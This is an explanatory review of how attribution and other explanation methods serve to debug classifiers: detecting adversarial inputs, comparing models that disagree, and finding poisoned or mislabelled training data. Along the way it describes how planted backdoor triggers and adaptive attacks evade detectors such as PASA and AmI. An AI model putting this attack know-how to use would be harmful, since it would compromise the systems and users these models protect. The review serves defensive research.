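# Explanation methods as debugging tools: inspecting adversarial inputs, comparing models that disagree and cleaning training data

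## Three debugging tasks and the explanation methods used for them

Explanation methods are procedures for explaining why a machine-learning model gave a certain output, in terms of its inputs, its internals or its training data. They are needed because training produces a very large collection of numbers and no rules that a person could read. They are often used for debugging, which means finding, understanding and repairing a fault in a model. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that engineers and scientists are the main users of explanations in deployed systems and mostly use them for debugging. The usual check on a model, its accuracy on a test set, can miss faults because a model can give correct outputs for the wrong reasons.

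### The three tasks

One debugging task is to work out why a model fails on a single adversarial example, an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. In a well-known case from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, someone changes a photograph of a panda by amounts too small to notice, and an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes) labels it a gibbon. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces this case. The person debugging wants to know which parts of the picture changed the label, and why the alteration worked.

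Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results, and the average size of a weight is m. If an attacker moves every value by a tiny amount ε, each in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε × m × n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so with ε = 0.007 the score rises by about 1,050 × m, although no single pixel has visibly changed.

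Another task is comparing two models that should agree but don't. For example, a bank retrains its credit model on newer applications, and the new version rejects some applicants the old one accepted, while overall accuracy stays the same. The bank has to find out which applicants get different decisions and which inputs cause the difference, then decide which model is right, if either is.

The third task is cleaning the training data. A spam filter learns from messages that users have marked as spam or not spam. Some users mark newsletters as spam just because they no longer want them, so the filter learns to block legitimate mail. Accidental labeling errors like these are called label noise. Poisoned data consists of training examples that someone has inserted or altered on purpose to change what the model learns.

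Attackers often use poisoned data to plant a backdoor, or trojan, a learned link between a trigger in the input and an output the attacker chose. The trigger can be a patch, an object, a style or a phrase. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier with twelve planted backdoors, one of which made it label pictures with a smiley-face patch as bullfrogs. The patch appeared in only 1 of every 3,000 training images, yet the backdoor worked on 95.8% of test pictures that contained it. Together, the twelve backdoors lowered the model's accuracy on clean pictures by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would give little warning. To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to reach the model before or during training, whereas an attacker can use an adversarial example against a finished model.

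### What goes in and what comes out

Explanation methods fall into families that differ in what a user has to supply and what the user gets back.

| Family | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A model and one input | A score for each part of the input |
| Training-data attribution | A model, its training set and one output or behaviour | A score for each training example |
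| Surrogate model | A model and many inputs | A small, readable model that imitates it |
| Feature synthesis | A model and a target output | A new input that sets off that output |
| Sparse autoencoder | A model's internal activations | A few active features out of many |

Feature attribution is the most widely studied family. Drawn on an image, the scores form a saliency map. The simplest version, from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score S for a class changes when one pixel changes slightly:

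scoreᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

Leave-one-out removes a part of the input and measures the damage. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied the idea to words and to a network's hidden units. In the notation of Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, f(x) is the probability that the model gives to its chosen class, and x₍ᵢ₎ is the same input with part i masked, for instance set to zero:

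scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x₍ᵢ₎)

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, needs a neutral starting point x′, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from x′ to the real input x and accumulates the gradient on the way:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so they account for the whole difference between the two outputs.

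A one-variable example from the same paper shows where the plain gradient fails. The model's output equals x from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. Moving from the starting point x = 0 to x = 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, and x is responsible for the entire difference. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, because the output no longer changes there. Leave-one-out gives the correct score of 1. Integrated gradients also gives 1, because the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, and the average of 1/2 is multiplied by the distance of 2.

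LIME and SHAP work without access to a model's gradients. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input by deleting random words from a text or greying out random patches of a picture. It runs the model on every copy and fits a weighted sum that predicts the output from the words or patches that remain. Copies close to the original count for more in the fit, and the weights of the sum are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", no list of patches can explain why. The same limit would presumably apply to a backdoor triggered by a style.

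*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. SHAP measures how much the model's expected output changes when a feature becomes known, and takes a weighted average of that change over all subsets of the other features. Exact computation is slow because the number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, so in practice people use approximations.

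These methods can disagree even on a trivial model. One example is a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a starting point of zero for both. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, while a Shapley average gives each input half. Leave-one-out gives each input a credit of 1, because removing either one brings the output to zero. Mathematical conditions can narrow the choice of method. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report counterexamples to the original arguments that only integrated gradients satisfies certain conditions, then prove its uniqueness under four other sets of conditions. Such proofs don't establish which method's scores will help an engineer find the fault.

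Training-data attribution scores training examples by how much they influenced a model's output. The direct way to score an example is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes, but this usually takes too much compute for a large training set. Influence functions estimate the change without retraining.

A surrogate model replaces the complex model with a readable one, such as a short decision tree. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME and several other attribution methods also fit a simple model, though it approximates the complex one only near a single input. A surrogate for the whole model covers more inputs but usually has to leave out more detail.

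Feature synthesis runs in the opposite direction from attribution, from an output to an input. Simonyan and colleagues start from a blank image I and adjust its pixels to maximise

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S is the score for the chosen class and the other term penalises extreme pixel values. The result is a picture of what the model responds to. Casper and colleagues argue that this is valuable for debugging because methods that analyse existing data can only reveal faults that the data happen to set off. If no picture in the test set contains the trigger, no saliency map of those pictures will show it.

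Sparse autoencoders work on activations, the numbers that a model computes internally between input and output. A single activation often takes part in several unrelated computations, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a list of activations a as a much longer list of features f, nearly all of them zero, and then to rebuild a from f. In a common version, training minimises

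‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|fⱼ|

where â is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises lost information and the other penalises the use of many features at once. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is most active, so the name is itself an interpretation that can be wrong. A crosscoder extends the method to two models at once.

### Testing with planted faults

To test whether an explanation helps with debugging, a researcher needs to know what the fault is. The faults in real models aren't known in advance, so researchers usually plant one, most often by changing the training data. They then give the explanation to people or programs and measure how often they find the fault, or how much the model improves after they act. A comparison group sees only the model's predictions, so that researchers can measure how much the explanation added.

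Idahl and colleagues sort earlier experiments into four setups. In Setup I, "Identify and Trust", participants see the predictions and explanations of one faulty model. They say what they think it relies on and whether they would trust it in the real world. Ribeiro and colleagues trained such a model on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning, 10 trusted the model before they saw explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The same students answered both times, so a second look at the photographs may account for part of the change.

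Setup II, "Model Comparison", shows participants explanations for two models with similar validation performance, only one of which has the fault, and measures how often they pick the sound one. The original experiment used two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One was trained on raw posts, in which some irrelevant words were strongly correlated with the label. For example, "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". The other was trained on a cleaned version of the posts. On held-out newsgroup posts, the faulty classifier scored 94.0% and the cleaned one 88.6%. On web pages about the same subjects, the faulty classifier scored 57.3% and the cleaned one 69.0%, so choosing by held-out newsgroup accuracy would have selected the wrong model.

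In Setup III, "Identify and Improve", participants can act on what they see, for example by marking input features for removal. The researcher then retrains the model and compares its performance before and after. Ribeiro and colleagues had crowd workers delete words from the faulty newsgroup classifier over three rounds. Each worker spent an average of 3.6 minutes per round, and accuracy on the web pages improved.

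Setup IV, "Data Contamination", tests methods that point to training examples. The researcher corrupts a fraction of the training set, then measures how many corrupted examples the method finds and how much correcting them improves the model. Koh and Liang, for instance, flipped 10% of the labels to test influence functions.

None of the four set-ups deals with adversarial inputs, but there the attacker's own alteration can serve as the known fault.

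The model must learn a planted fault, and the fault should resemble one that could occur naturally. Idahl and colleagues met both conditions by removing every negative review containing the word "movie" from a set of film reviews and training a model on the rest. On test sentences with that word, the model's accuracy fell to 47.5%, about the level of chance. But fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contained the fault, so a person inspecting explanations at random would encounter it at most about once in thirty tries. In many experiments, participants see only faulty cases and don't have to search for them, which can make an explanation method look more useful than it would be in practice.

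### Signal, algorithm and person

A report that an explanation method "works" for debugging can mean any of three things:

- The explanation contains a signal of the fault.
- An algorithm can use that signal.
- A person can use that signal.

Evidence for one of these claims does not automatically carry over to the next.

Casper and colleagues ran 16 attribution methods on pictures that contained a backdoor's trigger patch and measured how well each saliency map matched the patch's true position. Most of the methods struggled to beat an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes and uses no information about the model.

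Researchers can train a program on explanations to test whether it can use them to spot a fault. In an early version of this approach, *Simulated User Studies for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Plumb and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in a data set about adults' incomes. The program then had to judge from five examples whether the underlying model had learned from corrupted labels. It was right 81.2% of the time with SHAP scores and 55.8% with the model's predictions alone. On three other data sets, its accuracy with SHAP ranged from 71.6% to 99.5%, so how useful SHAP is for detecting this fault depends heavily on the data. The program's task was also easier than an engineer's would be, because it only had to detect that wrong labels were present, not identify them.

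People can miss an error that a program detects from the same explanations. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) planted a different error in the income data by replacing the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38. Given SHAP scores for 1,000 people, a program detected the error with 100% accuracy. Crowd workers who saw the same scores as scatter plots, after 15 practice questions, were right 67.4% of the time, while workers who saw only predictions were right 40.7% of the time. The explanations helped, but the workers failed to use much of the information in them. The participants were not data scientists, and there were only 20 in each group.

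The program's extra training examples probably do not explain the whole gap. In a separate task, predicting a model's output with the help of LIME, Chen and colleagues' program reached 94.2% after only 16 examples, while people in an earlier study by Hase and Bansal averaged 81.9%.

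## Detecting adversarial inputs from their explanations

A detector for adversarial examples is a program that flags inputs that somebody seems to have altered. Checking the input directly is difficult because attackers keep their changes too small to see. Several research groups have tried checking the explanation instead. Their detectors compute attribution scores for each input and automatically look for patterns that are unusual in clean inputs.

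### Screening the map instead of the picture

This approach works only if an attack changes the attribution map even when the picture looks the same. Yang and colleagues compared the maps of small photographs before and after an attack. The two versions of each photograph looked the same, but their maps differed drastically, and the attribution scores for the altered version were more spread out. Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks tend to push an input into an unstable region, where small further changes have large effects on the output.

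One objection is that attribution maps may be fragile. Earlier work found that small changes to a picture can disturb gradient-based maps, and if harmless changes disturb them as much as attacks do, a detector will constantly raise false alarms. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which models trained to resist adversarial examples also had steadier maps, which they take as a sign that the instability comes from the model rather than the attribution method. This evidence is indirect, so it is more useful to measure how often a detector raises an alarm on unaltered inputs.

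### Measuring the spread of the scores

ML-LOO, the detector that Yang and colleagues built, uses leave-one-out scores. Its simplest version has three steps:

1. Mask each pixel in turn and record how far the probability of the chosen class drops.
2. Measure the spread of the scores by their interquartile range (IQR), which is the 75th percentile minus the 25th percentile.
3. Raise an alarm if the IQR is above a threshold.

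In an example with invented numbers, a model labels a five-pixel picture "cat" with probability 0.95. An attacker changes the picture slightly, and the model labels the new version "dog" with probability 0.70.

| Masked pixel | Original: probability of "cat" | Score | Altered: probability of "dog" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
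| 3 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.75 | −0.05 |

With five scores, the 25th and 75th percentiles are the second lowest and the second highest. The IQR of the original is 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02, and the IQR of the altered picture is 0.25 − (−0.05) = 0.30, so a threshold of 0.05 would separate the two pictures. Pixel 4 matters a lot in the original, but this doesn't widen the IQR, because the IQR doesn't depend on the most extreme scores. Yang and colleagues also tried the standard deviation and the median absolute deviation. All three measures worked, and the IQR was slightly better.

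The simple version has trouble with attacks that make the model very confident in the wrong class. This is presumably because an output close to certainty hardly moves when one pixel disappears, so all the scores are close to zero. ML-LOO's full version (the "ML" stands for "multi-layer") therefore also looks at neurons inside the network. For a neuron n with activation fₙ(x), the score of pixel i is

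fₙ(x) − fₙ(x₍ᵢ₎)

The reasoning is that an altered picture starts out almost identical to the original and drifts away layer by layer, so neurons in the middle layers may still show uncertainty that has vanished from the output. Scoring these neurons needs no extra runs of the model, because each masked run already produces all the activations. ML-LOO computes an IQR for each neuron and combines the IQRs with a logistic regression, which converts their weighted sum into a probability that the input is adversarial. Setting the weights requires examples of both clean and adversarial pictures.

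### Detectors that learn from known attacks

Yang and colleagues tested ML-LOO in 2019 on three standard sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST) and colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They used six attacks. FGSM, the method of Goodfellow and colleagues, changes every pixel once, while PGD takes many smaller steps. C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, and DeepFool search for a very small change that alters the label. The Boundary Attack uses only the model's final decisions, and JSMA is designed to change as few pixels as possible. For each attack, the researchers trained the detector on 1,000 adversarial images and their originals, then tested it on another 1,000 pairs.

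When they allowed false alarms on 10% of clean pictures, ML-LOO detected over 95% of the adversarial pictures from most attacks. The results were less even at stricter settings. These are the detection rates for the C&W attack, where ResNet and DenseNet are two designs of image classifier:

| Pictures and classifier | Detected at 5% false alarms | Detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 98% |
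| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 98% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 84% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 70% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 66% | 7% |

ML-LOO's detection rate also depended on which attack it was trained on. Yang and colleagues trained one detector only on C&W examples from CIFAR-10 and tested it on the other five attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. It detected 97% of Boundary Attack examples, 96% of DeepFool examples and 91% of JSMA examples, but only 48% of PGD examples and 14% of FGSM examples. Detectors trained on PGD and FGSM had detected 98% and 99% of examples from those attacks, respectively.

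The attack's confidence level mattered too. A detector trained on C&W examples of mixed confidence caught 94% of high-confidence examples but only 21% of low-confidence ones. This is surprising, since the simple version was meant for low-confidence examples. Those examples probably still contain the signal, but the regression had learned weights that suited other examples.

*When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) introduced SHAP signatures, a method that also needs adversarial examples for training. It applies SHAP to the neurons in the network's penultimate layer because these represent high-level features rather than single pixels. Each neuron gets one SHAP value for each class, so the CIFAR-10 classifier, with 64 neurons in that layer and 10 classes, gives a signature of 640 numbers. A second neural network then learns to distinguish the signatures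 of clean pictures from those of adversarial ones.

In one example, an attack made the classifier label a picture of a car as a cat. The signatures of normal cars had five distinctive rows. The altered car's signature kept two of these rows and had a cluster of high values typical of cats. A mixture like this is easier to interpret than a single IQR, although Fidel and colleagues call their interpretation speculation.

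Fidel and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen adversarial input a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The signatures reached 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. When the researchers left each kind of attack out of the training data in turn and tested on that attack, the AUCs were 0.965 and 0.973.

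That looks like much better transfer than ML-LOO achieved, but the test was easier. Fidel and colleagues trained each detector on every attack in the collection except one combination of an algorithm and a way of measuring the size of the change. The training data could therefore include the same algorithm with a different measure. They left attacks tailored to their detector for future work.

### Detectors that learn what is normal

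A defender may not have examples of the attack that is coming. An alternative is to learn how explanations of clean inputs behave and raise an alarm when an explanation is unusual. Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, did this by adding random noise to each picture and measuring how much the model's response changed. Their method takes two measurements. If η is the noise, Z(x) the model's raw class scores (its logits) and IG(x) the integrated-gradients map, they are

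δ₁ = ‖Z(x + η) − Z(x)‖₁

δ₂ = ‖IG(x + η) − IG(x)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes. PASA sets a threshold for each measurement from 5,000 clean pictures. To take invented numbers again, suppose that noise changes the logits of 95% of clean photographs by at least 8 in total. A threshold of 8 then gives 5% false alarms, and a photograph whose logits change by only 3 triggers an alarm.

The detector in this example flags an image because it reacts too little to noise, which may seem backwards. On MNIST, adversarial images did react more strongly to noise than clean ones, but on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet (a collection of larger photographs), they reacted less. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that adversarial photographs lie far from anything in the training data, where a little noise makes no difference, while clean photographs lie close to a boundary between classes. Because the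 direction of the effect varies, a detector has to learn it for each kind of data.

PASA sets its thresholds without adversarial examples, but Bhusal and colleagues chose its noise level by checking which worked best on a validation set that included adversarial pictures. They also give two versions of the decision rule. In one, PASA raises an alarm if either measurement is suspicious, and in the other, only if both are.

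Averaged over attacks, PASA's AUC was 0.93 on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet classifier, 0.80 with an older design called VGG, and 0.79 and 0.87 with two ImageNet classifiers. But against a weak version of BIM, an attack similar to PGD, its AUC on one ImageNet classifier was 0.37, worse than chance. PASA is designed for attacks that limit how much any single pixel can change, and its AUC was 0.59 against a PGD attack that instead limits the overall size of the change. When Bhusal and colleagues tested attackers who knew how the detector worked, its AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.98 to 0.69, though each altered picture took about 28 seconds to make instead of 0.065.

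It isn't obvious how much the explanation adds to a detector that already measures the change in the model's output. For a network with a single layer and weights w, the integrated-gradients score has a simple form:

scoreᵢ = (f(x) − f(x′)) × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)wᵢ / Σⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)wⱼ

Here x′ is the neutral starting point. Bhusal and colleagues use this formula to argue that the change in the map is roughly proportional to the change in the output. In such a network, δ₂ would therefore give a defender little information beyond what the output already provides. Deeper networks can behave differently. In the experiments with VGG on CIFAR-10, the change in logits was a better signal than the change in the map. With ResNet, the change in the map alone did almost as well as both together. On ImageNet, the combination was clearly better than either one.

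Bhusal and colleagues also tested a simplified form of ML-LOO that learns only from clean pictures. Its average AUC was 0.90 on MNIST, but 0.51 and 0.61 with the two CIFAR-10 classifiers. The simplified form used one layer and replaced leave-one-out with integrated gradients, so the test does not replicate ML-LOO. Still, the results suggest that the spread of attribution scores is a weak signal on colour photographs when the detector has no adversarial examples to learn from.

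*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (Sharma, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to network security. The underlying model reads 39 features of the traffic from internet-connected devices, such as packet counts and protocols, and classifies the traffic as benign or malicious. An attacker alters malicious traffic so that the model classifies it as benign. The fingerprint of a piece of traffic is its list of SHAP values.

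The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a list of numbers and then rebuilds it. It learns only from fingerprints of unaltered traffic, so it should rebuild those well and others badly. The detector raises an alarm when the squared error ‖z − ẑ‖² between a fingerprint z and its rebuilt version ẑ is above 0.02. Sharma and colleagues set this threshold so that about 99% of the clean fingerprints in a validation set had errors below it.

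On a test set of 10,000 clean and 10,000 adversarial inputs for each attack, the detector missed 52 FGSM examples, 96 DeepFool examples and no PGD examples. It raised 45 false alarms, a rate of 0.45%. A comparison detector trained on FGSM examples missed 1,023 FGSM, 3,351 DeepFool and 790 PGD examples, and raised 265 false alarms.

These are the best figures of any detector in this section, but they call for caution. Sharma and colleagues did not report an attack tailored to the fingerprints. They define the fingerprints as coming from malicious traffic, so "clean" appears to mean undisguised malicious traffic, and the false-alarm rate on harmless traffic could differ. The attacks also change the 39 numbers directly, and Bhusal and colleagues, who ran a similar test on network data, warn that such changes may not correspond to any traffic an attacker could really send. Finally, the published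 SHAP values for FGSM and DeepFool are identical for all 39 features, which may be an error because the two attacks work differently.

### A test set with only adversarial examples

*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao et al., 2018) presents AmI, a detector for face recognition whose excellent results mean very little. Its premise is that a correct identification should depend on features that people understand, such as the eyes, nose and mouth. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, describe three steps. AmI first finds the neurons that respond to such features, which it calls witnesses. It then makes a copy of the network in which the witnesses are stronger and the other neurons weaker. Finally, it runs both networks on a photograph and flags the photograph as adversarial if they name different people.

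Tao and colleagues reported detection rates between 85% and 98%. According to Ma and Ye, Carlini (2019) then found that AmI did not resist the C&W attack. Ma and Ye ran the original code on the original data and got much lower rates at the default setting. They could reproduce the published figures only by adjusting one parameter, β, separately for different attacks. In the table, "first" and "next" are two versions of an attack that makes the network identify the input as a chosen person.

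| Attack | Published detection rate | Rate at the default β of 60 | β that reproduces the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the picture, first | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch on the picture, next | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, next | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

A defender doesn't know in advance which attack is coming, so couldn't choose β this way. The formula for strengthening a witness shows what the parameter does. AmI multiplies the neuron's activation v by

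1.15 + 1 − e^(−(v − min)/(βσ))

where min is presumably the lowest activation among the witnesses and σ is their standard deviation. For a neuron five standard deviations above the minimum, the multiplier is about 1.23 when β is 60 and about 1.78 when β is 5. A smaller β therefore distorts the network more, and the two networks become more likely to disagree about any photograph, altered or not.

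The published evaluation could not reveal this problem. Ma and Ye found that its test set contained only adversarial examples, so it could not measure false alarms. A program that raised an alarm on every input would have scored 100%.

In their own test, they used the C&W attack to produce 6,705 altered photographs and set β to 5. The original network misidentified 1,320 of them, and AmI flagged every one. The network still named the right person in the other 5,385, but AmI flagged 4,948 of those (92%). Because those photographs came from failed attacks, the false-alarm rate on unaltered photographs may be different.

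The same test undermines AmI's explanation of its alarms. If the original network fails because it relies on features that people don't understand, strengthening the features they do understand should often restore the right answer. In all 1,320 cases, the altered network instead matched the face to a different wrong person, so its disagreement with the original network is no evidence that relying on eyes and noses would have given the right answer. Ma and Ye also found that results changed with the operating system and software framework, though they checked only a handful of faces.

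### How many alarms are real

When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low and accurately measured. Suppose a detector catches 95% of adversarial inputs and raises false alarms on 5% of clean ones, and one input in 1,000 is adversarial. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are adversarial, and the detector catches 95 of them. The other 99,900 are clean and produce 4,995 false alarms. An analyst would have to review 5,090 alarms, of which about 2% are real.

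In general, if a share p of the inputs is adversarial, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is a, the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)a)

Researchers usually test on equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, which makes p one half and hides the problem. The table applies the formula to the detector above and to two published results.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alarms if half of inputs are adversarial | Real alarms if 1 in 1,000 is adversarial |
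|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector in the example | 95% | 5% | 95% | 1.9% |
| ML-LOO, C&W attack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet | 86% | 1% | 98.9% | 7.9% |
| Attribution fingerprints, DeepFool attack | 99% | 0.45% | 99.5% | 18% |

A detector that catches 95% of attacks would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be real. Yang et al. and Bhusal et al. report detection rates only for false-alarm rates of 1% and above. With 1,000 clean pictures, their tests could hardly have measured much lower rates, because a rate of 0.1% would be a single false alarm.

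The one-in-1,000 figure is only an illustration, and the true share of adversarial inputs depends on who is attacking and how often. If one input in ten were adversarial, 68% of the first detector's alarms would be real. The detector could therefore help during a known attack even if it is close to useless on an ordinary day.

The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on what happens after each one. 5,000 may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second automatic check, but probably not if a person has to investigate each one.

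### What an alarm leaves unexplained

An alarm shows that an input's explanation is unusual compared with those of clean inputs, but it does not establish that anyone tampered with the input. Yang and colleagues and Bhusal and colleagues both took their clean test pictures from those the classifier had labelled correctly, so their false-alarm rates leave out ordinary mistakes, such as a blurred photograph that the model mislabels. If such pictures also have unusual attribution scores, an analyst can't tell from the alarm whether the cause is an attack or a difficult picture.

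Most of these detectors also discard the detail that would make an explanation useful to a person. ML-LOO's simple version reduces thousands of scores to one number, and PASA reduces them to two. The SHAP signature method keeps the detail but passes it to a second neural network, whose decision is not explained. None of these methods identifies the correct label or shows why the alteration worked.

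The traffic fingerprints come closest to giving an analyst a usable lead. Sharma and colleagues ranked the 39 features by their SHAP values before and after each attack. A feature named IAT, which in network data usually stands for the time between packets, ranked 33rd in clean traffic. It rose to 2nd under FGSM and 4th under PGD, while the most important feature stayed the same. An analyst who saw IAT near the top of a fingerprint could start by checking that feature, but a high score means that the model relied heavily on it, and the attacker may have changed a different one.

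## Explaining why an adversarial input works

An attribution-based detector can flag an adversarial input, but an engineer repairing the model also needs to know how the alteration produced the wrong output. Engineers usually find out by comparing the model's internal computations on the adversarial input and its clean version.

### Comparing the two versions layer by layer

The comparison has four steps:

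1. Pair the adversarial input with its clean version.
2. Run the model on both and record the activations at each layer.
3. Find the layer where the two sets of activations part, and the neurons that differ most there.
4. Change those neurons, run the model on the adversarial input again and see whether the error disappears.

The last step matters because many of the differences may be unrelated to the error. The gap between the two versions tends to grow with depth, so a large share of the neurons in late layers may differ. Suppose 200 neurons differ in one layer, but 190 of them don't affect the label. A diagram of all 200 would be accurate, but an engineer who picked a neuron from it at random would get an irrelevant one 95% of the time.

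Two common ways to change a neuron are ablation, which sets its activation to zero, and patching, which replaces the activation with the one from the clean run. Ablation is simpler, but the neuron's activation may rarely be zero, so the output can change just because the network is in an unusual state. Patching avoids this problem but needs a good clean counterpart to the adversarial input. With either method, the engineer should also test the changed model on ordinary inputs, because a change that removes the error may damage other behaviour.

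### Visual tools for image classifiers

Several visual tools help with the first three steps. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced AEVis, which displays datapaths, the neurons and connections most responsible for a prediction. According to a 2020 paper with the same title, the user usually loads a trained classifier and three groups of pictures. If the classifier labels altered pandas as gibbons, the groups are altered pandas, ordinary pandas and ordinary gibbons. AEVis extracts the datapaths and lets the user compare them, first by layer and then by neuron. The user can look for the layer where the altered pandas leave the panda datapath and join the gibbon datapath.

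*Bluff* (2020) presents a similar tool, which highlights the neurons and connections that an attack exploits. In the published version, users could not test a suspicion about a neuron by deleting it and watching the prediction change, though the developers planned to add this feature. The developers had also not yet run any formal user studies.

You, Tse and Zhao (2023), in *Panda or not Panda?*, point out that AEVis and Bluff show a few examples on a single model. Their tool, AdvEx, covers a whole data set and shows two classifiers side by side. It reduces the activations just before each classifier's output to a position on a flat map, where each picture is a dot. One half of the dot has the colour of the true class and the other half the colour of the predicted class. As the user makes the attack stronger, the dots move and change colour. A user can, for instance, compare an ordinary classifier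 with one that had adversarial training, meaning that its training data included adversarial examples.

AdvEx clearly shows which classes an attack confuses, but not where in the network the confusion starts, because its map covers only one late layer. You et al. evaluated AdvEx with 12 novices and 7 experts and report that it was highly effective for learning about attacks. This is weaker evidence that it helps with debugging, since learning how attacks work is a different task from finding the fault in a particular model.

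### Two accounts of what the attack exploits

An analyst who finds the right neurons may still not know what they represent. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that classifiers rely partly on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label on clean data but stop predicting it after small changes to the input. People do not notice these patterns or do not recognise them as meaningful. On this account, the altered panda image contains a real statistical sign of gibbons that is invisible to us.

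The best-known evidence comes from training on wrong labels. Researchers alter pictures so that a model misclassifies them, then train a new model on the altered pictures with the wrong classes as labels. For example, an altered picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". The new model still classifies ordinary pictures correctly, so the alterations must carry information that is useful for recognising real cats.

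The other account starts from superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions in a layer. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and there is not enough room for all the directions to be at right angles. The features therefore interfere with each other. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, the network's reading of feature j is

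aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ)

Interference is the sum of the small amounts that other active features add to a feature's reading. An ordinary picture activates only a few features, so the sum usually stays small. But if 100 features each overlap with "gibbon" by 0.05, and an attacker activates each of them by 0.1, together they add 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the gibbon reading, although each adds only 0.005. This is the same arithmetic as in Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, with features in place of pixels.

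Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition can also explain the result with wrong labels, because the interfering features are useful ones. The experiment therefore doesn't settle which account is right. The accounts differ more clearly on the source of the weakness, which Ilyas and colleagues attribute to the patterns in the data and the superposition account attributes to how the network stores those patterns. If the superposition account is right, the same pattern could be fragile in one network and robust in another.

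Gorton and Lewis tested their account on toy models that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in a real model directly. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which is an indirect sign of less superposition. PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, but the simpler FGSM attack raised it only to 128.

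In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the overlaps between a small network's features to calculate which alteration should work best. The cosine similarity between this prediction and the alterations that PGD found was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When the network had enough room to keep all its features at right angles, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

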